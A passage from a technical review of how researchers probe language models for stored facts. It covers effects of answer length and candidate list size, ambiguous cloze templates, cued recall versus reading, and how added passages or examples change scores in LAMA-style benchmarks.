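The label's length doesn't affect the ranking results because all candidates in the model are assumed to be equally long. Suppose each extra token lowers a candidate's score by 1. A three-token label and a three-token rival both lose 2 points, so the gap between them stays the same. A one-token rival loses nothing, so the label has to make up 2 points to beat it. The label's length matters by itself when a language model writes freely, but only differences in length matter when it ranks candidates. The effect of those differences depends on whether the probe adds or averages the log-probabilities.

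### The first token is the hardest

Real models predict some tokens of an answer more easily than others. For example, a model that has already written "Buenos" rarely gets "Aires" wrong. Sok and colleagues measured how uncertain Llama-3.1-8B was at each position of its answers to trivia questions, and found that uncertainty was highest at the first token and dropped sharply after that. Uncertainty at the first token alone separated right answers from wrong ones nearly as well as the average over the whole answer.

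The simple model exaggerates the effect of length. Sok and colleagues report exact-match scores for all their English questions and for those with longer answers, so the scores for one-token answers can be calculated. Llama-3.1-8B got about 56% of the one-token answers right and 49% of the longer ones. If it had a 56% chance of getting each token right, it would get only 18% of three-token answers right. The 70B version got about 67% of the one-token answers right and 63% of the longer ones.

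Even these small gaps may not come from length. The two groups contain different questions, and longer answers are harder to match exactly because people can write them in more ways. Multilingual BERT's accuracy fell much more in X-FACTR with the independent decoder, but that decoder predicted each token independently of the others.

To get a one-token answer right, a model must also end the answer after that token. When Sok and colleagues supplied the first token of the correct answer, the best models got only 93% of the questions right where that token was the whole answer. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, extended "Colorado" to "Colorado River".

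### Most candidates are not serious rivals

The simple model is also wrong about long lists. With $q = 0.99$ and the 21,000 tokens that Petroni and colleagues used, accuracy would be almost zero. BERT-large scored 32.3% on T-REx, which is the accuracy the simple model gives for about 110 rivals. Most of the 21,000 tokens are the wrong kind of word for any one blank, so adding a thousand more words like "quickly" would hardly affect accuracy.

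Extra options may also make little difference when a model can work out the answer before using the list. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (2025) compared questions with 5 and 11 options. On school mathematics problems, the study found no statistically significant difference in accuracy for GPT-4o or the Llama models. On a set of simple reasoning questions, every model's accuracy changed significantly, and GPT-3.5's rose in some versions of the test and fell in others.

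Plausible rivals aren't independent of each other either. Khan and colleagues tested this with Laya, the small model that reads a text and a list of options. They used nested lists, in which each longer list contains all the options of the shorter ones, and also paired the correct option with each rival separately. With 24 labels for support tickets and staff requests, a further-trained version of Laya chose the correct label in about 97.5% of these pairs. If the results of the pairs were independent, the correct label would beat all 23 rivals in 56% of cases. It did so in 75.0%, and accuracy on the full list was 79.7%.

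The 56% and 75% figures differ because the mistakes cluster on certain texts. Suppose a model always ranks the correct answer above every wrong one on 80% of the questions, and above each wrong one 87.5% of the time on the rest. It would also get 97.5% of all pairs right, but its accuracy with 24 options would be 81%, because all its mistakes would come from the same fifth of the questions, however many options there were.

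The further rise to 79.7% is probably specific to models that read all the options together. In Laya, adding options increased the correct label's lead over a given wrong label. A probe like BEAR scores each candidate separately, so the correct label ranks first exactly when it outscores every other candidate in a pairwise comparison.

Khan and colleagues also found that the score of the strongest rival predicted Laya's mistakes better than the number of rivals that beat the correct label. This fits the earlier LAMA example, where "Manila" alone kept "Philippines" out of first place. The correct label won 97.4% of pairs against labels from its own subject area and 97.6% against labels from the other area, which suggests that sorting candidates by topic is a poor way to predict which ones will cause mistakes. This doesn't contradict the point about words like "quickly", because all 24 labels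 were plausible names for a type of request.

### Which effect can change the order of models

In the simple model, answer length can change which of two language models does better, but a longer list can't, because the one with the higher $q$ is ahead at every list length. For example, a language model with a probability of 0.8 per token gets 80% of the answers right if its tokenizer keeps each answer as one token, while one with a probability of 0.85 gets only 61% if its tokenizer splits each answer into three.

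The same thing can happen in ranking when the tokenizer splits the label but not its rival. Lesci and colleagues estimated that splitting a string in two lowered its log-probability by about 1 in a model with 850 million weights and by 2.88 in one with 57 million. Suppose both models would prefer the label by 1.5 in log-probability if both names were single tokens. If the tokenizer splits only the label, the larger model will still prefer it by about 0.5, while the smaller one will prefer the rival by about 1.4. A researcher might conclude that only the larger model has stored the fact.

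Choosing facts by the length of their answers can also change how models rank. On all the trivia questions that Sok and colleagues used, Gemma-3-27B scored 83.9% and Qwen-2.5-72B scored 83.8%. On questions whose answers had at least two tokens, Gemma scored 83.0% and Qwen 83.2%. These differences are too small to show which model has more factual knowledge. But the two-token minimum selected 6,560 questions for Gemma and 7,157 for Qwen, so the two models were no longer scored on the same set of questions.

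*Broken Tokens?* (2025) provides a larger example, in which the researchers split the text that models read into more tokens than usual without changing the wording. On trivia questions, splitting the text into single characters lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score from 76.6% to 63.0%, Qwen-2.5-7B's from 70.0% to 66.2%, and OLMo-2-7B's from 70.0% to 35.2%. However, the experiment changed how the models read the questions, not how many tokens they needed for the answers.

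Longer lists can also change how models rank. In Lee and Son's Korean spelling test with the harder sentences included, HyperCLOVAX-Think scored 92.6% with four options and A.X-4.0 scored 89.0%. With 100 options, HyperCLOVAX-Think fell to 21.2% and A.X-4.0 to 56.6%. HyperCLOVAX-Think chose one of the first 20 positions 71% of the time, so part of its decline probably came from having to process a long list in the prompt.

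A reversal can also happen when a probe scores each candidate separately, because one model's mistakes may be concentrated in fewer questions than another's. The model in the earlier illustration chose correctly in 97.5% of pairs and got 81% of questions right with 24 options. Another model might choose correctly in 98% of pairs, with its mistakes spread evenly over all the questions. It would do slightly better with two options but would get only 63% of questions right with 24.

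Comparisons between short and long lists of answer choices are harder to interpret when the questions also change. *LEXam* (2025), a benchmark made from law exams, reports that DeepSeek-V3's score fell from 58.6% with 4 choices to 16% with 32, while DeepSeek-R1's fell from 57.5% to 24.9%, putting R1 ahead. But *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) notes that the 4-choice and 32-choice groups contain different questions, so the longer lists may not be the only reason for these changes.

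### What else changes with answer length

Long names also tend to be rare, and rarity can have a large effect even when the number of candidates stays the same. Oji and colleagues tested a model trained on English and then Persian, using English sentences with wrong answers that were hard to rule out. It got 60.6% right when the subject was globally well known and 21.1% when the subject came from the Persian-speaking world, where chance was 20%. The typical subject appeared about 196,000 times in the English training text in the first group and 284 times in the second. If the answers about Persian subjects also have more tokens, which seems likely for the names of Iranian towns, sorting these facts by answer length could make much of this gap look like an effect of length.

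Differences in difficulty between relations can create a similar false effect. Suppose a model correctly answers 70% of questions about countries and 30% of questions about universities, regardless of answer length. If the test has equal numbers of each, and 90% of the countries but only 10% of the universities have one-token names, the model will score 66% on one-token answers and 34% on longer ones. Comparing answers within each relation would remove this difference.

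Removing long answers from a test often shortens the list of candidates as well. Suppose a relation has 60 candidates, each the answer to one fact, and 20 of them have several tokens. If a researcher drops those 20 answers and their facts, 40 candidates remain. In the simple model with $q = 0.99$, accuracy rises from 55% to 68%, even though the long answers were no harder than the others. LAMA's rule has a similar effect on an open vocabulary, because it limits both the labels and all the competing candidates to single tokens.

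Information about length can shrink the output space too, as it did when Jiang and colleagues gave multilingual BERT the right number of blanks.

### An experiment that would separate the two effects

Sok and colleagues compared answers of different lengths, but the questions also differed. Khan and colleagues, and Lee and Son, kept the questions the same and varied the list of possible answers, but did not vary answer length. No published experiment seems to vary both while keeping the facts the same.

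Splitting the labels differently in an existing model would be the cheapest way to vary their length. However, a model normally sees only one way of splitting a word during training, so a lower score could come from the unfamiliar tokens instead of their number. A cleaner experiment would train two models:

1. Choose several relations, each with at least 120 possible answers of similar frequency.

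2. Randomly divide the answers in each relation into two halves. Build one tokenizer that keeps the first half whole and splits each name in the second half into three tokens, and another that does the reverse. Then train two otherwise identical models on the same text, one with each tokenizer.

3. Test both models on every fact, first by letting them write the answer and then with nested lists of 5, 25 and 60 candidates. Use some lists whose candidates all come from the same half as the label, so that they are equally long, and others that mix the two halves.

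Every name would then be one token for one model and three for the other, while its rarity, its relation and the competing answers stayed the same. Two training runs would be enough because each would test the effect on hundreds of names. This is feasible for a small model, since Oji and colleagues trained several with 572 million weights for their study. The result might not hold for much larger models, where splitting a name may matter less.

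If the simple model is right about equally long candidates, splitting them all should not change accuracy on those lists. On mixed lists, the effect of splitting could depend on the number of candidates. Suppose splitting lowers the label's chance of beating each rival from 99% to 97%. In the simple model, accuracy would fall from 97% to 91% with 4 candidates, but from 79% to 48% with 25. A study that measured the effect of length with only one list size could therefore greatly underestimate or overestimate the effect at another size.

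## Prompts that leave out needed context

A probe's prompts can be unclear even if its scoring is fair. Given "Buffalo was founded in ___", three readers might answer with the year the American city was founded, the year its football team was founded, and "New York". All three could know the fact that the probe is meant to test. A wrong completion is evidence of missing knowledge only if the prompt identifies one fact and makes clear what kind of answer it needs.

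### Unclear subjects and kinds of answer

When Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) labelled the people, places and things mentioned in English Wikipedia for *LMEnt*, they had to account for the fact that "Buffalo" can mean either the city or the Buffalo Bills. The surrounding text in an article usually makes clear which one is meant, but a fill-in-the-blank template includes the name without that text.

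Names of people cause the same problem. *Comparing Template-based and Template-free Language Model Probing* (Shaier, Bennett and colleagues, 2024) includes the prompt "Dennis B. Sullivan (born ___)". Several people may have this name, and the blank could take a month, a year or a place. In the matching Wikipedia sentence, "Sullivan was born in Chippewa Falls Wisconsin in ___", only a date fits.

LAMA's prompt "Dani Alves plays with ___" has the label "Barcelona". BERT-large's top five answers were three football clubs (Santos, Porto and Sporting) and two countries (Brazil and Portugal). The prompt fits both a club and a national team, and because it gives no date, it fits every club Alves joined.

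Some relations are too broad for any template. Wiland and colleagues left Wikidata's "country" relation out of BEAR because it connects countries to such things as events, ships, websites and technical standards, and they could not write one sentence that made sense for all of these. A list of candidates of one type would remove the countries from the Dani Alves example, but it would not supply the missing date or show which of two people called Sullivan is meant.

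### Several correct answers

Wiland and colleagues criticise LAMA using the prompt "Germany shares a border with ___", for which LAMA counts "Poland" as correct and "Denmark" as wrong. Germany has nine neighbours, so a test with one fact for each would contain nine identical prompts with nine different labels. A model gives the same answer to the same prompt, so even one that had learned all nine neighbours would score at most one in nine, or 11%.

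LAMA removes the other listed objects before ranking, so "Denmark" counts as a mistake only if the data doesn't list it or if a later study skips this step.

LAMA often leaves out correct objects. Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024), in *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?*, built a dataset called MyriadLAMA from a version of LAMA that excludes names that give away the answer. They searched T-REx for further correct objects for the same subjects and relations, which raised the number of triples from 27,106 to 34,048. For example, if LAMA lists only the guitar as John Lennon's instrument, MyriadLAMA can add the piano.

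Researchers have handled such relations in different ways. In *Can Prompt Probe Pretrained Language Models?* (2022), Cao, Lin and colleagues dropped LAMA's many-to-many relations and kept 32 others. MyriadLAMA accepts any listed object, so a model that knows one of Germany's neighbours gets the same credit as one that knows all nine. *Extracting Multi-valued Relations from Language Models* (2023) describes a stricter test that asks for a list of candidates and then applies a separate rule to decide which to keep. The rule is needed because the number of correct objects is generally unknown and the model's probabilities don't clearly show which candidates are true.

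### Prompts that allow almost any answer

The ConceptNet part of LAMA has prompts that barely limit the answer. Each is a sentence from Open Mind Common Sense, a collection of everyday statements, with the object blanked out. If several sentences contained both the subject and the object, Petroni and colleagues picked one at random.

One of the resulting prompts is "Typing requires ___", with the label "speed". BERT-large's top five answers, with their log probabilities, were "patience" (−3.5), "precision" (−3.6), "registration" (−3.8), "accuracy" (−4.0) and "speed" (−4.1). Their probabilities range from about 3% down to 1.7% and total only 11%. The model spread the other 89% over thousands of other tokens. By contrast, it gave Paris about 60% as the place where Adolphe Adam died.

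"Patience", "precision", "accuracy" and "a keyboard" are all reasonable answers to the typing prompt. On prompts like this one, P@1 gives credit only for matching one person's choice of words, which in this case was "speed". A model that had read the original sentence during training might get the point without knowing any more about typing.

Other examples have the same weakness. The label for "Time is ___" is "finite", while BERT-large's top three predictions were "short", "passing" and "precious". For "A pond is for ___" the label is "fish", but the model ranked "swimming" higher. Some ConceptNet prompts, such as "Ravens can ___", are much clearer. BERT-large's 19.2% on this part of LAMA therefore reflects both what the model knows and how often it chooses the same word as the label when other answers are also reasonable. Counting any answer in the top ten would reduce the problem, but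 it would also credit a model for words to which it assigned low probability.

### Direct recall, cued recall and reading

A longer prompt often turns a wrong answer into a right one. What we can infer from this about a model's stored knowledge depends on how the added words helped.

- In direct recall, the prompt states the subject and relation clearly, and the model produces the object from its weights. A model that completes "The capital of Uganda is ___" because it learned the capital is an example.
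- In cued recall, the weights also hold the fact, but the model produces it only if the prompt brings back the wording or setting in which it learned the fact. In the same way, someone may be unable to quote the seventh line of a song but sing it easily after the sixth.
- In reading, the prompt contains the answer or implies it, and the model copies it or works it out. The weights need not hold the fact at all.

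When recall depends on cues, a failure is hard to interpret because the model may not have stored the fact, the prompt may have lacked the right cue, or both. If a different prompt then succeeds without giving the answer away, the model had stored the fact and the first prompt lacked the right cue.

A single failure is still some evidence that the fact is absent, and its strength depends on how well the prompt works. Let $k$ be the share of facts that the model has stored and $r$ the share of stored facts that the prompt brings out. If the model never guesses correctly, the probability that it has stored a fact it failed to give is

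$$P(\text{stored} \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{k(1-r)}{k(1-r) + (1-k)}$$

Suppose a model has stored 60% of the facts in a test. If a prompt brings out 95% of the stored facts, a failure lowers the probability that the model has stored the fact from 60% to 7%. If the prompt brings out only half of them, the probability falls to 43%. Researchers rarely know $r$, the share of stored facts that a prompt brings out, because measuring it requires a set of facts that the model has certainly stored.

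### Facts that a model stores but cannot produce on request

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) created such a set by inventing 100,000 people with unique names. A six-sentence biography gave each person's birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and city of work. The researchers chose these details independently at random, except that the city of work depended on the employer.

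They trained a model with 124 million weights on the biographies until it predicted the first token of each detail correctly more than 99% of the time. Then they trained it further on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested it on the other half. When each person had one biography with the sentences in a fixed order, the model answered 9.7% of the test questions correctly. It did best on birth dates (33%), which always came straight after the name. Training a model with 682 million weights on each biography 1,350 times did not solve the problem.

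To find out when the facts became available, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to read them from the network's internal state at different points in a biography. The classifier identified the employer with 99.5% accuracy just before the employer's name, but with about 2% accuracy at earlier points.

This is cued recall. The preceding sentences gave the birth date, birth city, university and field of study, all of which the researchers drew independently of the employer. The model couldn't have worked out the employer from these details, so they must have helped it retrieve what was already stored in its weights.

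The model answered 41% of the questions correctly when its training text included five differently worded biographies per person, and 96.6% when the order of the sentences varied as well. With the varied order, the classifier could identify nearly every detail before the biography had stated any of them, so the person's name alone was enough of a cue.

These were small models trained on artificial text, and large models read many versions of well-known facts. This variety may also help models recall other facts that they read only once. When Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each, accuracy on the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although their own biographies stayed the same. However, the added text had to be similar to those biographies. In a version with more natural biographies, replacing the celebrities with Wikipedia and books did not help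 the model answer questions about the original people.

The experiment also used questions instead of blanks. But a prompt like "Anya Briar Forger had a professional role at ___" would probably have failed too, because it copies the sentence about the employer without the four sentences before it.

### How much the wording changes the score

Wording has a large effect in tests on ordinary models, although nobody knows exactly which facts those models have stored. Wiland and colleagues report that BERT-base's accuracy on capitals dropped by about 80% when the template used "has its governmental seat in" instead of "the capital of", while Llama 2 models showed no drop. A few countries have their government outside the capital, but far too few to explain BERT-base's drop.

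The researchers suggest that BERT saw little variety in writing style because it learned mainly from Wikipedia, which would make this a case of cued recall. Or BERT might simply not connect "governmental seat" with capitals. Either way, it could name these capitals when the prompt used the more familiar words, so its failures with the other template don't show that it lacked the facts.

Averages can hide this sensitivity, because a set of templates that works badly for one relation may work well for another. BERT-base's overall score of 18.4% on BEAR, which covers 60 relations, varied by only about 0.4 points between the three sets of templates.

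Cao and colleagues wrote at least five prompts with the same meaning for each of their 32 relations. The table gives average P@1 in percent with LAMA's own prompts and with the worst and best prompt for each relation.

| Model | Worst prompts | LAMA's prompts | Best prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 23.45 | 39.08 | 46.73 |
| RoBERTa-large | 15.64 | 32.27 | 41.35 |
| BART-large | 16.21 | 27.68 | 38.93 |
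| GPT-2 XL | 11.19 | 24.19 | 33.52 |

On the languages people speak, BERT-large's score ranged from 3.90% to 65.44% depending on the prompt. Some prompts are awkward English, such as "X is a goods of Y" for ownership, so poor scores on those are unsurprising. The best scores may also somewhat overstate the model's knowledge, because a prompt can raise the score by making the most common answers more likely. Still, BERT-large scored almost eight points higher with the best alternative prompts than with LAMA's own, which were ordinary sentences.

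The name used for the subject also affects the answer. BERT-large gave Washington as the capital of "the U.S." but Chicago as the capital of "America". "America" is ambiguous, but "Einstein" and "Albert Einstein" normally refer to the same person, who was born in Ulm. BERT-large gave Berlin as the birthplace of "Einstein" and Vienna as the birthplace of "Albert Einstein". When Cao and colleagues tried up to five names for each subject, all four models kept the same answer for fewer than 40% of the facts.

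MyriadLAMA tests wording on a larger scale, with 100 templates for each of 41 relations. Zhao and colleagues wrote five templates per relation by hand, had GPT-4 paraphrase each one 19 times, and used human reviewers to remove poor versions. Combined with alternative names for the subjects, the templates produce about 6.5 million prompts for 24,643 subject-relation pairs.

BERT-large scored 24.5% with one LAMA template per relation but averaged 11.0% across MyriadLAMA's prompts, even though MyriadLAMA accepts more answers. Two prompts about the same fact produced the same prediction only 17% of the time. Some of MyriadLAMA's templates have a question-and-answer format, which may not suit a model like BERT.

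Given four example facts from any relation, Llama3-8B scored 52% on average, and two of its answers about the same fact agreed 22% of the time. Some of the disagreement must be between different correct answers, such as "guitar" and "piano", and not just between a correct answer to one wording and a wrong answer to another. If correct answers to a prompt always matched, two answers would agree at least 27% of the time at an average accuracy of 52%.

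### Templates compared with natural sentences

Researchers can blank out the answer in existing sentences instead of writing more templates. Petroni and colleagues did this for up to 100 facts per relation from T-REx. For each fact, they hid the object in ten Wikipedia sentences that mention the fact and recorded how highly each model ranked the correct word. The two BERT models and one version of ELMo ranked it near the top on average, and their rankings varied least from one sentence to another.

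These three models were also trained on Wikipedia, so they may have memorized some of the exact sentences. The original ELMo was not trained on Wikipedia but did almost as well as BERT, which suggests that memorization does not fully explain the results. The test also excluded facts with fewer than ten matching sentences, so the remaining facts are probably better known than average.

Shaier and colleagues tested 16 masked models on the same facts, using both natural sentences and templates as prompts. The models chose from all the answers in the dataset. On T-REx, they averaged 21% with natural sentences and 11% with templates. On Google-RE, they averaged 9.4% and 2.5%. BERT-large had the largest gap, with 72% on T-REx's natural sentences and 30% on its templates.

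The natural prompts can help a model in several ways, so it would be wrong to conclude from BERT-large's 72% score that it had stored 72% of the facts and that the templates missed more than half of them. One natural prompt is "Tan Jiexi (born December 2, ___ in Shenzhen, China), is a Chinese singer-songwriter", while the template version is "Tan Jiexi (born ___)". The longer sentence makes the test fairer by showing that the answer is a year and saying who the person is. It may also repeat text that BERT saw in training, which would make the test a form of cued recall. Finally, it gives details from which a model could estimate the year, and this is closer to reading because the details make a guess more likely to succeed.

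Shaier and colleagues also built a dataset from biomedical abstracts published after all the models had been trained, so that the models couldn't be recalling the sentences from training. The models averaged 12% on genes and 18% on chemicals, compared with 1.1% or less on two sets of biomedical templates. Natural context can evidently help even when the sentence is new to the model. However, the facts and possible answers also differed between the datasets, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the context helped. Some of the sentences also nearly give away the answer. In one, the model has to name the gene that encodes "the amyloid precursor protein", and the gene's usual name, APP, abbreviates those words.

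The models' rankings also depended on the type of prompt. RoBERTa-large ranked seventh of 16 on T-REx's natural sentences and twelfth on its templates. With templates, models more often repeated the same answer for different subjects, which suggests that the short prompts contained too little context for them to distinguish one subject from another.

### Rules for clearer prompts

Recent projects use language models to write cloze prompts and give them rules to prevent some of these problems. Gottesman and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash turn questions into sentences for causal models to complete. They told it to keep all the context in the question, add a few words if the question is unclear, stop right before the answer, and keep any label that shows the kind of answer needed. For example, "What TV network does Funny or Die Presents air on?" becomes "Funny or Die Presents airs on the TV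 network", which rules out a country or a date as the next words.

The rules can't fix every question. Another example in the instructions starts from an incomplete question about a journalist who worked as a police informant. The resulting prompt ends with "during the controversial". The next word could be the name of a scandal, but "1990s" or "investigation" would also fit.

*PPU-Bench* sets stricter rules for its prompts about famous people. Each prompt must have a single short answer, and the rules exclude vague phrases, yes-or-no answers, lists, and blanks that could take either a year or a place. Its model example is "Stephen King's nationality is ___". "Typing requires ___" and "Germany shares a border with ___" would both fail these rules because each has many correct answers.

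Clear prompts don't guarantee high scores. Before any attempt to remove knowledge, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.69 out of 1 on *PPU-Bench*'s text-only questions about sensitive facts, but only 0.17 on the cloze versions. Most of this gap may come from the scoring, which measures how much of the reference answer the model's answer repeats. The questions have full-sentence reference answers, such as "Stephen King's nationality is American". A model that answers "Stephen King's nationality is British" repeats four of the five words and scores 0.8, while the same mistake on the cloze version scores 0.

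Neither set of rules covers cued recall. "Anya Briar Forger's employer is ___" is clear and has exactly one correct answer, but the model trained on a single biography of her would probably still fail to complete it.

### Does a poor prompt only loosen the lower bound?

If Petroni and colleagues are right that LAMA's scores are a lower bound, the only harm from a poor prompt is that the test misses some facts the model holds. That may be acceptable to someone who only wants to show that a model holds at least a certain number of facts, and who can rule out guesses in some other way.

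However, a lower bound can be too loose to be very informative. The model trained on single biographies had learned to reproduce nearly all of the details, but the questions elicited only 9.7% of them.

This is a bigger problem for comparisons between models. Suppose one model has stored 40 facts and a prompt brings out 30 of them, while another has stored 60 and the same prompt brings out 25. The test ranks the first model higher, although both scores are valid lower bounds. Cao and colleagues found that the ranking of their models depended on the prompt for 31 of the 32 relations. For ownership, four prompts put three different models first.

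They also showed that averaging each model's results over several prompts and names makes comparisons more stable. In 1,000 random selections of 20 relations, the most common ranking of eight models appeared only 5.5% of the time with randomly chosen prompts and names, but 68.5% of the time with averaging. But an average measures how easily typical wordings bring out a fact. A model may have stored the fact even if it gives the right answer to only one good prompt out of five.

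The lower-bound argument doesn't help researchers who want to show that a fact is absent, for example after they have tried to delete it. They need an upper bound, which failed prompts don't provide. *PPU-Bench* therefore includes tests of whether supposedly forgotten answers return when the questions are paraphrased or follow a neutral sentence such as "This is a piece of news". If the answers don't return, deletion is more likely, but some other cue might still bring them back.

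A poor prompt can also raise the score. BERT-large correctly completed "Ravens can ___" with "fly", but a model that had learned only that birds fly could do the same. When a prompt gives little information about the particular subject, a model can predict a common word without knowing the fact, and that prediction counts as knowledge if the word matches the label.

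## Adding examples and passages to the prompt

When a short template doesn't get a model to produce a fact, a researcher can add text to it, such as a paragraph about the subject or a few completed examples of the same kind of fact. This often raises the score a lot, but the added text may state the answer or make it easier to guess.

### Four kinds of passage

The team behind LAMA also measured the effect of supplied context. Petroni, Lewis and colleagues (2020), in *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions*, tested BERT-large on LAMA's prompts again, this time adding one of four kinds of passage:

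- The relevant passage is the Wikipedia text that LAMA stores with each fact, cut to at most five sentences. It always gives true information related to the fact, and often contains the answer.
- The retrieved passage is the first paragraph that DrQA's search component finds in Wikipedia.
- The generated passage is five sentences by a causal model with 1.4 billion weights, trained on news, which continues from a question about the fact.
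- The misleading passage is the relevant passage for another fact, with the same relation but a different subject and answer.

The table gives P@1 in percent.

| Facts | No passage | Misleading | Generated | Retrieved | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birthplaces | 16.1 | 14.5 | 8.5 | 43.5 | 70.6 |
| Birth dates | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 43.1 | 98.1 |
| Places of death | 14.0 | 12.6 | 6.0 | 35.8 | 65.1 |
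| Google-RE, average | 10.5 | 9.5 | 5.3 | 40.8 | 78.0 |
| T-REx, average | 32.3 | 31.8 | 31.1 | 43.1 | 62.6 |
| SQuAD | 17.4 | 17.4 | 15.8 | 34.3 | 61.7 |

The birth dates are the clearest case. Wikipedia biographies usually open with the date, as in "Giacomo Tedesco (born February 1, 1976 in Palermo)", so BERT-large can copy the year from the passage. Copying explains the rise from 1.4% to 98.1% even if the model had stored none of the dates, though in principle it could have stored nearly all of them and needed the passage only as a reminder. Petroni and colleagues likewise presented their results as evidence that BERT can find answers in a passage without further training. With retrieved passages, BERT did about as well as DrQA on Google-RE and SQuAD, and much better on T-REx.

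They also counted how often each kind of passage changed an answer on T-REx, and checked whether the passage contained the correct answer. The figures are percentages of all T-REx facts.

| Passage | Corrected, answer in passage | Corrected, answer not in passage | Spoiled, answer in passage | Spoiled, answer not in passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 0.9 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 3.1 |
| Generated | 4.6 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 6.2 |
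| Retrieved | 14.0 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 3.9 |
| Relevant | 32.6 | 1.4 | 3.5 | 0.1 |

Relevant passages corrected 34.0% of the answers, and the passage contained the answer in almost all of these cases (32.6 of the 34.0 percentage points). Retrieved passages without the answer corrected 3.2% and turned 3.9% from right to wrong, so they did slightly more harm than good.

Petroni and colleagues interpret the 3.2% as cases where BERT used related information to choose the right answer, and some of them may be. But misleading passages that didn't contain the answer also corrected 2.4%, even though they were about a different subject, so almost any extra text seems to turn some wrong answers into right ones. The comparison is rough because fewer of the retrieved passages lacked the answer.

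The paper's examples show that a corrected answer is hard to interpret. For "Allan Sandage works in the field of ___", BERT-large's first choice without a passage was "engineering". When given a retrieved passage about the first variable stars detected in another galaxy, the model answered "astronomy" with a probability of almost 1. It may have already stored the fact that Sandage was an astronomer, and the passage helped it retrieve that fact. Or it may have stored nothing about him, since a passage about stars and galaxies suggests astronomy whoever the subject is.

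For "Giacomo Tedesco plays in position ___", the model's first choice was "center". With a retrieved passage in the prompt that mentioned Tedesco and his brothers playing football, the model changed its answer to "midfielder", which is correct. The passage identifies the sport, which leaves the model only a few positions to choose from.

### Separating the passage from the prompt

BERT was trained both to fill in hidden tokens and to predict whether the second of two pieces of text followed the first in the original document. A special token marks the boundary between the two pieces, and Petroni and colleagues used it to separate the prompt from the passage.

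With this boundary, misleading passages lowered BERT-large's average score by only 0.5 points, from 30.5% to 30.0%. With the prompt and the passage merged into one piece of text, the score fell by 12.4 points. The boundary also raised the scores with retrieved and relevant passages.

Their explanation is that BERT learned to make less use of a second piece of text that doesn't seem to belong with the first. The model classified only 10% to 14% of the misleading passages as following from the prompt, compared with 89% to 99% of the other kinds. RoBERTa, whose training didn't include this classification task, lost more from misleading passages, and a boundary marker made less difference to it. This fits the explanation, but RoBERTa also differs from BERT in other ways.

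Generated passages show the weakness of this filter. BERT classified at least 95% of them as following on from the prompt, but many were wrong or useless. The passage for Sandage contained questions about how many hours a week he worked and whether he got paid, and BERT predicted "finance".

When a prompt includes a passage, the score depends partly on how the model treats the boundary between the passage and the test sentence. If a misleading passage lowers the score by 12 points in one format and by half a point in another, the drop can't measure how firmly the model has stored the facts.

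### Removing the answer from the passage

Hiding the answer wherever it occurs in a passage doesn't always stop the model from inferring it, as Cao, Lin and colleagues found in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (2021). They masked the answer in the passage and tested whether the model could restore it. Passages helped mainly when they stated the answer or when the model could restore the masked answer from the surrounding words. For example, if "Florence" is masked in a passage about a composer, the model may still infer it from mentions of the Uffizi and the river Arno.

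Cao and colleagues treat both cases as leakage of the answer. This is a reasonable precaution, but it may exclude some real recall, because a model that has stored the composer's birthplace can also use that fact to restore the masked word. The test doesn't show whether the model relied on the passage or on its memory of the person.

A more recent benchmark, from *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), uses passages without the answer to test what current models have stored. The researchers took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave each model the article's text up to the word just before the answer, typically about 100 words. The model had to complete the sentence or answer a question placed after the same text. They counted a fact as stored, or "encoded", if the model was right in more than half of its gradable responses on either task. They used a language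 model to select facts whose answers the earlier text shouldn't give away.

A fact counted as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it without the passage. Two asked for the original answer, and two reversed the fact and asked for its subject. By these criteria, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but they failed to recall a quarter to a third of them without intermediate reasoning.

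If this is right, leading models' failures on these facts are mostly failures of recall. But the criterion for recall is stricter than the one for storage, because a model must pass all four recall tests but only one of the two storage tests. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing each test, with or without a passage, and the results are independent. It would meet the storage criterion for 99% of the facts and the recall criterion for 66%, and the 33-point gap would come entirely from the difference in strictness.

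The same problem affects the comparison between rare and popular facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited pages and recalled 63.3% of those it had stored. For the most-visited pages, the figures were 99.5% and 84.6%. The researchers conclude that rare facts are mostly stored but hard to recall. However, requiring four correct answers magnifies any difference in reliability, and accepting one out of two hides it. A fairer test would compare the same question with and without the passage, and the benchmark contains both versions.

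Letting the models reason before they answer gives better evidence of recall failures. Reasoning adds no outside text, so the answer has to come from the weights, through recall, inference or a guess. In the models built to use it, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they had stored but couldn't recall directly. It recovered at most 20% of the facts that models apparently hadn't stored. Since the questions don't require several steps, Calderon and colleagues think that reasoning mainly helps the models find facts they already hold.

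The passages may still imply some answers. Gemma 3 with 1 billion weights failed both storage tests for 85% of the facts, so a weak model can't infer most answers from the text. A stronger model may infer more. Testing this would require similar passages about people and places that weren't in the model's training data.

### Example facts

Less obviously, completed facts about other subjects can help a model answer by showing what kind of answer is expected. Like LAMA's prompt about Dani Alves, "Neuer plays for ___" fits both a club and a national team. If the prompt begins with "Ronaldo plays for Portugal", the answer should clearly be a country. *How to Query Language Models?* (Adolphs, Dhuliawala and Hofmann, 2021) added such examples to LAMA's prompts.

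Ten randomly chosen examples raised BERT-large's score on T-REx from 32.5% to 42.1%. Ten examples about similar subjects raised it to 44.8%, slightly above the score of an earlier method that combined up to 40 paraphrases of each prompt. On Google-RE, however, ten examples about similar subjects lowered the score from 10.5% to 7.0%. The effect also varied widely between T-REx relations, as the table shows in percentage points.

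| Template | One example | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| is affiliated with the ___ religion | +51.0 | +70.0 |
| is located in ___ (a continent) | +47.8 | +55.8 |
| plays ___ music | +12.8 | +54.5 |
| is a ___ | +8.2 | +24.4 |
| is developed by ___ | −8.3 | −6.8 |
| is the capital of ___ | −16.3 | −8.6 |

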